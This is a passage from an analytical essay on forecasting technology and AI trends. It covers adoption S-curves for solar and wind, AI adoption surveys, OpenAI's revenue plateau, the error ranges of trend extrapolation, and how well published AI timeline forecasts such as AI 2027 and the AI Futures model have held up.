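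On a logistic curve with growth rate k and ceiling L, growth reaches a maximum of k·L/4 per year. The researchers found that estimates of this maximum stayed fairly stable as new data arrived, while estimates of L changed greatly, so the model does not start by estimating L. For each technology, they simulated 13,000 worlds of 150 countries each. A machine-learning program then learned how growth in the countries that adopted early related to growth in the whole world, and gave a range of likely outcomes for the real world.

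They also allowed each country two bursts of growth. In Greece, Australia and China, yearly additions of wind or solar power peaked, and growth later became faster than before, often after a change of policy. An S-curve fitted between the bursts would have put the ceiling too low.

The researchers tested the model by giving it data up to 2015 and comparing its forecasts with the shares of the world's electricity in 2023.

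| Method | Solar | Onshore wind |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 12% | 13% |
| Logistic | 1.5% | 5% |
| PROLONG, middle forecast | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| PROLONG, 50% interval | 3.6–6.3% | 7.1–8.8% |
| Actual | 5.3% | 7% |

For solar power, the exponential forecast was more than double the actual figure, and the logistic forecast was less than a third of it. PROLONG did much better, but its developers already knew the outcome and chose the version of the model that performed best in such tests. A forecast recorded in advance would be stronger evidence.

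The ranges also become very wide. The model's 90% interval for solar power in 2050 runs from 10% to 47% of the world's electricity. Jakhmola and colleagues say that industry forecasts based on actual projects are usually more accurate for the next five years, and that their model cannot predict sudden shifts such as geopolitical upheavals.

### How many people and firms use AI

Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on what researchers count. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau. In a household survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. A survey of executives implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used some form of AI. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% has its inflection point at 50%, so the first figure is well before that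 point, the second is just before it and the third is far past it.

Firm size explains much of the difference. Firms with at least 250 employees adopt AI most often. They employ 56% of workers but make up only 0.9% of firms, so the Census Bureau's figure mostly reflects small businesses.

No share can exceed 100%, which sets a latest date for the end of each measure's recent growth, just as a spending cap did for computing power. The table uses Allen's figures for workers and, for firms, the Census results tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

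| Measure | Latest share | Growth over a year | Latest end of that growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 25% (November 2026) | 47% | mid-2030 |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% (November 2025) | 31% | early 2029 |
| Workers who use it daily | 12% (November 2025) | 32% | mid-2033 |

Growth could slow much earlier, because some firms and workers may never have a use for AI. Nobody knows how many.

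An upper limit on use per person is even harder to estimate. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Among American firms that have adopted AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Both the hours of use and the number of functions could still grow a lot.

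According to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), OpenAI announced on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users. The upper limit on paying users is the world's population, which is about 80 times that number, but how many people are willing to pay is unknown.

### Slowdowns that did not last

Several people thought they had found a slowdown in these data. By November 2024, Salesforce's *AI Urgency Is Up but U.S. Adoption Is Slowing* reported that the share of American workers using AI had risen only from 32% to 33% in three months, compared with a rise of 8 percentage points in a similar period a year earlier. Growth also paused in the household survey. Use at work was 33% in August 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), and Allen's figures imply it was about 31% that November. A year later it was 41%,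 after the fastest quarterly growth since the survey began.

By September 2025, AI adoption among large companies had fallen from 14% to 12%, according to Census Bureau survey data cited by Fortune (2025). Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw this as the start of a slowdown. Arpit Gupta, a finance professor at New York University, concluded that "trillions in AI cap ex should probably be reconsidered", according to ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption*. Cap ex is long-term investment, here mainly in data centres.

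Two months later the Census Bureau changed its question, which ended that measure. It had asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services" and now asked about "any of its business functions". Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment* that the reported share of all firms using AI jumped from about 10% to about 18%. Among manufacturers it rose by 159%.

Responses to the new question form a consistent series. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, updated Apollo's chart and found that adoption among large firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The September 2025 dip was not the start of a lasting plateau, though the old question might have shown a slower recovery.

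Growth also looked weak in the spring of 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that adoption had "hovered between 17% and 20%" since December, with no significant change among firms with fewer than 20 employees. Individual surveys vary by about a percentage point, which can hide slow growth, so averaging six at a time gives a clearer trend.

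| Twelve weeks ending | Average share of firms using AI | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | |
| 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | 1.0 |
| 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | 1.9 |
| 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | 2.5 |

Adoption was growing at a rising percentage rate. The three-point formula for a logistic ceiling requires that rate to fall, so it cannot estimate a ceiling from these averages.

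The Census Bureau changed the wording again in October, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" after a presidential order. The result was 24.6% just before the change, and the next two were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new term seems to have had little effect on the total.

Firms' plans were a better guide than the apparent slowdowns. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and Allen found that adoption at the end of June matched this. At the end of 2025, about 21% expected to, and the survey for late June 2026 found that 21.7% did. Two successes are not many, but firms' plans contain information that past adoption rates do not, much as construction schedules help energy forecasters predict next year's solar farms.

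To forecast more than six months ahead, a forecaster has to assume a ceiling on adoption. Suppose adoption among firms, now 25%, follows a logistic curve and is currently growing at the past year's average pace. If half of all firms eventually use AI, the inflection point is now. If three-quarters do, it comes around January 2028, and if all do, around the end of 2028. A ceiling much below half is hard to reconcile with the fact that adoption was still accelerating in October.

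Knowing that adoption cannot exceed 100% thus narrows the possible dates to a range of about two years. This is a narrower range than anyone can give for capability, but it assumes that adoption follows a logistic curve, which the recent acceleration does not fit.

### Has OpenAI's revenue reached a turning point?

The most recent claim of a slowdown is based on revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, attributes these figures to anonymous sources quoted by *The Wall Street Journal*.

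Before then, revenue had risen by about 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). At that rate, about 14% a month, annualised revenue would have grown from $50 billion to about $65 billion in two months. The internal expectation works out at about $62 billion, so OpenAI had apparently counted on growth continuing at nearly the same pace.

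Part of the confusion about the trend came from accounting. In September, news organisations widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced the difference to sales through cloud companies. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. For certain sales of this kind, OpenAI records only its own share. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to show investors what OpenAI's revenue would be under Anthropic's method.

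The apparent 29% fall from that $70 billion to November's $50 billion comes from comparing figures calculated by different methods. By OpenAI's usual method, the September figure was already almost $50 billion, a source told Reuters, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Revenue therefore stayed flat, and the difference in methods does not explain why.

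Annualised revenue is also an informal measure. A company takes its revenue for a month, or even a day, and extends it to a full year, so a temporary problem can have a large effect on the figure. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* reports that when OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models on 17 November, a billing mistake gave most users a discount. Some users therefore bought fewer credits than they otherwise would have. But an employee announced a correction on 25 November, so the mistake can explain at most a little over a week of a two-month plateau.

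Growth stopped too abruptly for a market saturating along an ordinary S-curve. Growth of 50% a quarter means doubling every five months, and a logistic curve that starts at that pace takes about 16 months to slow from half its original growth rate to a tenth. The share of American firms using AI also kept rising in September and October, which makes a general halt in adoption less likely. It does not prove that total spending rose, because the new customers may spend little.

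There is more evidence that customers chose competitors. Early testers criticised GPT-6.2, and one still preferred an Anthropic model for coding. Google's new Neon model was gaining market share. Huxiu reports a 5.9% share of developers' spending after the GPT-6.2 launch, compared with 23.9% at the same stage after the GPT-6 launch in September.

Huxiu also reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's. The accounting difference exaggerates this lead. If adjusting for it raised OpenAI's $10 billion in the same proportion as its annualised figure, from $50 billion to $70 billion, OpenAI's revenue would be about $14 billion and Anthropic's would be about 1.2 times that. These figures cover the quarter before the plateau, so they don't show where customers went in October and November.

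The plateau may still be a pause between successful products. GPT-6, which was popular, launched during the third-quarter surge, and a better successor could start another burst of growth like those in national solar markets. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "rapidly growing" and that annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. Huxiu reports that its advertising revenue rose from $2 billion to $3 billion a year, but that is only about 6% of its total revenue.

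A weak product and stronger competition therefore explain the flat revenue better than saturation or accounting, though the evidence comes mostly from anonymous sources and covers only two months. To find out whether total AI spending has slowed, an analyst would need the combined fourth-quarter revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI business, counted the same way. Anthropic went public in November and must now publish regular accounts, but OpenAI is still private.

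## How far ahead can AI trends be forecast, and with what probability?

Two months of flat revenue are hard to interpret when nobody knows how far AI revenue usually strays from its trend. Researchers have measured this for the costs of older technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly cost data on 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk, and tested how well extending the trend would have predicted later costs.

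### How errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen. For each year in the records, they calculated the average change in cost over the previous five years and extended it up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened.

Their model assumes that the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount each year, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year also sets back every later year. If σ is the typical size of a shock, m the number of years of data and τ the number of years ahead, then

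average squared error ≈ σ²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the bracket comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from the estimated growth rate, which is always slightly wrong and adds the same error every year. With seven years of data, the bracket is 2.6 for a forecast two years ahead and 14 for one seven years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the whole expression, so it is about 2.3 times as large at seven years as at two.

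In the tests, errors grew with forecast distance about as predicted, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as this formula implies. Good and bad years tended to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the model fit well at nearly every distance.

The formula assumes that the trend never breaks. Some of the real trends did break, and the measured errors include those breaks. Farmer and Lafond concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. However, they chose the 53 technologies by looking at the complete records. That selection excluded nuclear power because its cost rose, which an early forecaster could not have known.

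### A rough error range for time horizons

Applying the formula to METR's time horizons requires a value for σ, which we can estimate only roughly from the data. Greenblatt put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. Since then, the doubling time has been about 3.6 months. These times correspond to 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

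Farmer and Lafond's data suggest a higher σ. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, with σ equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement rate, both in natural logarithms. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, that gives a σ of about 1.4 doublings. This estimate extrapolates beyond their data, because time horizons have grown faster than the cost of DNA sequencing fell, and DNA sequencing was the fastest-improving technology in the set.

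The table shows the typical error for both values, with seven years of data.

| Years ahead | σ = 0.7 doublings | σ = 1.4 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 doublings (1.7-fold) | 1.5 doublings (2.8-fold) |
| 2 | 1.1 doublings (2.2-fold) | 2.2 doublings (4.7-fold) |
| 4 | 1.8 doublings (3.4-fold) | 3.5 doublings (11-fold) |
| 7 | 2.6 doublings (6-fold) | 5.2 doublings (38-fold) |

A planner who can tolerate a typical error of a factor of three could extend the trend by one to three and a half years. If squared errors are again twice as large as the formula implies, this falls to between seven months and two years. The errors are smaller when expressed as dates. At one doubling every 3.6 months, an error of two doublings shifts a milestone by about seven months.

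These figures do not account for a lasting change of pace. The three yearly rates increased in sequence, which looks more like an accelerating trend than random shocks. If the pace halved now, from 3.3 doublings a year to 1.7, a forecast extending the old trend would be 3.3 doublings too high after two years and nearly 12 after seven. For long forecasts, the chance of such a break matters more than all the errors in the table.

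### Forecasts about a year ahead

On 14 January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes. Ajeya Cotra forecast that day, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. She gave a 60% chance that the result would fall between 15 hours, her 20th percentile, and about 40 hours, her 80th.

Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure them.

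By November, METR had estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, Cotra's January median was 0.7 doublings too low, and the result was at her 80th percentile. Her forecast was reasonable for one made almost a year ahead. Her revised guess is at least 1.3 doublings too high so far, although METR may publish higher estimates before the year ends.

Greenblatt first overestimated AI progress and then underestimated it. He expected somewhat faster progress in early 2025 than AI companies achieved, so in August 2025 he lengthened his timelines. He predicted a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years and cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, a 170-day doubling time gives about 15 hours by November 2026, which is 1.4 doublings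 too low.

Greenblatt has since changed his mind again, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He had expected AI progress to be a little slower in 2026 than in 2025, and now expects it to be considerably faster. He had underestimated AI on large software tasks whose results are easy to check. He thought time horizons on such tasks would be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now estimates about 20 times.

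Cotra's and Greenblatt's forecasts missed by about as much as the typical errors in the table. This is not an independent check, because the data used to estimate σ include the same recent growth.

In a larger test, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the results at the end of 2025 with the median forecasts of 421 people surveyed around the end of 2024.

| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
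|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
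| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for test scores were good, although OpenAI announced soon after the survey opened that its o3 model had already scored 24% on FrontierMath, which gave people who responded later an advantage. The Cybench forecast was the least accurate. Measured by the odds of success, which have no upper limit, it was 1.5 doublings too low, while the SWE-bench forecast was 0.8 doublings too high.

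Forecasters who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for one year as those who expected it later, so those forecasts did not show whose long-range view was better.

### Direction, speed and effects

Nearly all forecasters correctly expected AI to keep improving, but they were less accurate about whether the pace would rise or fall. Greenblatt expected slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, and *AI 2027* predicted that slower growth in computing power and staff would hold back progress.

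In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026, they had raised the preliminary figure to about 75%.

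That overall grade depends on how the graders weight the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power. If every prediction had counted equally, the average in February would have been 75% and the median 84%. The grade for time horizons also depends on which version of the forecast they use. Progress was at 104% of the pace that their 2025 model implied for such a scenario, but 66% of the pace shown in a graph they had published, which contained an error.

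By November 2026, the same scenario was too slow on one measure and too fast on another. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was already speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. But the 2025 model implied that AI would reach a time horizon of about three working weeks at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, while METR's latest estimate was about one working week at only 50% reliability.

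Forecasts of AI's effects outside tests had larger errors, in both directions. The 2025 survey underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the starting figure was outdated. The three companies' revenue was already about $6.4 billion. But even tripling that, the fastest growth many respondents expected, would have given only $19 billion.

Revenue may beat expectations again this year. Cotra's median forecast for the same three companies in December 2026 was $110 billion, with an 80th percentile of $300 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. That and OpenAI's $50 billion in November already exceed her median, even without xAI, although the two companies use different accounting methods.

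Respondents to the survey overestimated public concern about AI, and *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers in 2025. Naam finds an especially large gap between the scenario and measurements of practical work. At 80% reliability, the scenario's time horizons are 111 times as long as those OpenAI has measured on its own work and 114 times as long as Google's. A forecaster can therefore be nearly right about test scores but wrong about revenue and usefulness.

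### Who has the better record?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

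This ranking comes from a period when progress sped up, which favors forecasters who habitually predict fast progress. The ranking could reverse after a slowdown.

Some published records are hard to interpret because the forecasts did not include probabilities. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its year-ahead predictions from 2018 to 2025, marking 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. That 48% success rate could be excellent if the predictions were bold, or poor if they were safe.

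Longer forecasts are also harder to grade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) examines eight major predictions from an essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027. After two years, three were on track, one was clearly wrong, and the other four were still undecided.

### How long does a trend last?

Scott Alexander recommends Lindy's law in Astral Codex Ten for trends that nobody understands. Without any curve fitting, the law gives a trend that has lasted t years a t/(t + s) chance of lasting at least s more before it turns. The formula treats the present as a random moment in the trend's life, so the share of that life already over, f, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend's total length is t/f, which is at least t + s when f is no larger than t/(t + s), and the chance of that is t/(t + s).

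Alexander admits that the start date is somewhat arbitrary. The table shows how much it matters, counting up to 2026 as he does.

| Trend starts with | Years so far | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 | 13% |
| GPT-1, 2018 | 8 | 20% |
| Start of the "scaling era", 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| Faster growth in time horizons, 2024 | 2 | 50% |
| Anthropic's recent speed-up, late 2025 | 1 | 67% |

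All these dates are defensible, but they refer to different trends. AI could keep improving, as it has since 2012, while the tenfold yearly growth in time horizons stops. A forecaster who uses the rule therefore has to name the trend first.

The assumption that a trend is observed at a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to publish charts once a trend has become striking. OpenAI published its chart of training compute after about six years of rapid growth. The rule would have given a 14% chance of the trend ending within a year, and growth stalled at about that time. When METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, the trend had probably already broken. Two cases are too few to refute the rule, but they suggest that trends may be older than average when analysts start extending them.

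The rule also implies that the longer a trend has lasted, the less likely it is to end soon. That seems reasonable for a habit or an institution, but an epidemic gets closer to its peak as fewer people remain susceptible. Spain's records were 30 days old on 29 March 2020, so the rule would have given a 40% chance of a peak within the next 20 days. The peak came on the 20th day. Castro and colleagues had given only a 26% chance that the first lockdown would ever stop the epidemic. One good result for a rule that ignores lockdowns proves little, but it shows that a detailed model does not necessarily give better probabilities.

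### Averaging over several curves

A forecaster who is unsure which curve is right can give each one a weight w and average their predictions:

P = w₁·P₁ + w₂·P₂ + w₃·P₃ + …

Moss's four curves fit METR's data about equally well but give different probabilities that AI will have a 50% chance of success on one-month tasks by the end of 2028. Judging from the intervals, the probability is roughly 85% under the exponential, almost 100% under the quadratic and the power law, and almost zero under the saturating curve. Weighting the four curves equally gives about 70%. Giving the saturating curve a weight of 10% raises the probability to 84%, and giving it 50% lowers the probability to 47%.

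Forecasters should update the weights as new data arrive. In Bayesian statistics, they do this by multiplying each curve's weight by the probability the curve gave to the new data, then rescaling the weights to add up to 100%. Because the four curves explain the past equally well, the weights stay at their initial values until the curves' predictions diverge. Averaging therefore shows how much the forecast depends on the initial weights, but it doesn't help forecasters choose them.

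Averaging forecasts works best when the methods make different mistakes, but methods for forecasting technology often make the same ones. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared simple time trends with Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage whenever cumulative production doubles. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though it used more data. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

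### The AI Futures model

A model of how AI progress happens can give reasons to prefer one curve over another. The best-known attempt at such a model is from the AI Futures Project. The version behind *AI 2027* forecast when AI would match the best engineer at a leading company on any coding task while being much faster and cheaper. One of its methods extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons to that level.

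The forecast depends heavily on whether each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the time horizon is 40 hours and the next doubling takes four months. Reaching about five working years takes eight doublings, or 32 months at a steady pace. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the eight doublings take 23 months, and if each takes 20% less, they take 17 months. With these shrinking doubling times, the time horizon would become infinite after 40 and 20 months, respectively. But the first two doublings take less than two weeks longer on the steady trend than on the 10% one, so the two are hard to distinguish from early data.

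In 2025 a critic who writes as titotal published a detailed critique of the model. The AI Futures Project answered the main objections in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It agreed that a graph it had shared was not typical of the model's results, dropped one argument for ever-faster doublings, and accepted that one of its benchmark forecasts was inconsistent with the trend in time horizons. It paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes and used some of the criticism when it rebuilt the model.

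*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents the rebuilt version, which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. A major reason was that its authors expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Their forecasts then moved back towards earlier dates. The table shows the median forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, who usually expects the fastest progress on the team. An automated coder is an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers, and a superhuman AI researcher is one it would value more than all its human researchers.

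| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The spring change came partly from new time horizon data, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the team added two alternatives to time horizon as starting points for the model: AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizon had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough.

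METR's November report on Anthropic caused the largest revision. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

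They compared several methods:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Runs of the model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending AI's help to research per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
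| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

These dates differ by little more than a year, but most of the methods use recent data from Anthropic, so an error in that data would shift several dates in the same direction. The earliest date also relies on the few, unusual simulations that produced such a large speed-up.

A good model can give a 4% chance to an event that then happens, but the event should still reduce confidence in the model. If someone had been 80% sure of the model, and the best alternative gave the speed-up a 30% chance, they should be only about 35% sure of the model after seeing the speed-up. The reduction should be smaller in practice, because METR's estimate is itself uncertain.

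### Did the forecasts move too far?

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that they did. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of Anthropic's speed-up, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI.

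Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes researchers as productive as Anthropic's staff reported. He calculates that if AI made each of them seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to keep using its latest AI instead of an older model. By the same method, that implies AI speeds up individual researchers only about 1.3 times and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times. The figures come from different companies and different questions, but the gap between them shows how much the conclusion depends on self-reports.

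He also objects that a superhuman AI researcher might not quickly become superhuman at everything else, because data from other fields could be slow to collect. METR's report contains no evidence about that step from AI research to other fields.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position in between, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He notes that small changes in acceleration can shift the dates a lot, as the example of shrinking doubling times showed. Tadepalli's and Mowshowitz's arguments are good reasons to widen the range of dates, but they don't rule out 2027.

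### Too few turning points

Checking any of these probabilities would require many independent trends. Time horizons have had one clear break in about seven years, the acceleration around 2024. If breaks come at random at a constant rate, the best estimate is one every seven years, which gives a 25% chance of a break within two years. This is close to Alexander's 22%, but the 95% interval around the 25% estimate runs from less than 1% to about 80%.

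Testing the 22% directly would take even longer. If the true chance of a break in any two-year period were 40%, an analyst would need about 46 independent periods, or 92 years of data on one trend, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

Farmer and Lafond got around this problem by combining data on 53 technologies, assuming that all followed the same kind of random process. AI researchers could also combine several measures of AI, but the trends in those measures often change at the same time. Reasoning models, for instance, improved many test scores at once, so ten tests on which progress sped up at that point are closer to one independent case than to ten.

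Forecasts of individual tasks have a similar problem. In January 2026 Cotra listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), by 13 August AI had definitely or probably done three of the easier tasks, including solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had arguably done one of the harder ones, producing publishable mathematics.

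Cotra judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. But if one more of the easier tasks is done by December, the final count will be four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones, exactly what her probabilities implied. Ten tasks are too few to show whether her 80% and 20% probabilities were right, since even with perfect calibration, three or fewer of the five easier tasks would be done about a quarter of the time.

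### Questions that would help

Forecasters could gather evidence faster by answering the same questions about changes of pace every quarter. Most existing questions are about a level, such as next December's time horizon, which a forecaster can get right without expecting a turn. A better question would be whether the total computing power of AI chips sold in the third quarter of 2027 will be less than twice that of a year earlier. At the current trend it would be 2.5 times as large, so a yes would suggest a slowdown. Another could be whether the share of American firms that use AI will rise by fewer percentage points in the first half of 2027 than in the second half of 2026.

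For capability, forecasters could predict whether the time horizon's doubling time over the next 12 months will be below three months, between three and six, or above six. To measure this, METR would have to keep some tasks that are unchanged and long enough. Forecasters also need to agree on how to settle questions if a measure disappears. The 2025 survey's question about the risk of AI persuading people was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

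The wording of a forecast also affects whether people can agree on its outcome. Cotra asked whether AI could write a publishable mathematics paper "from scratch". By August, AI had solved more than a dozen open problems, but readers disagreed about whether it could explain the results well enough to meet that standard.

Conditional questions can separate a trend from the decisions that might change it. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight AI experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of rapid acceleration if AI matched top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027. Forecasters could similarly give two estimates of the doubling time in 2027, one if AI companies keep increasing their computing power at the present rate and one if they agree to slow down. Only the estimate whose condition comes true can be scored. This halves the number of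 tests, but forecasters would not be marked wrong when governments or companies changed a trend they had predicted correctly.
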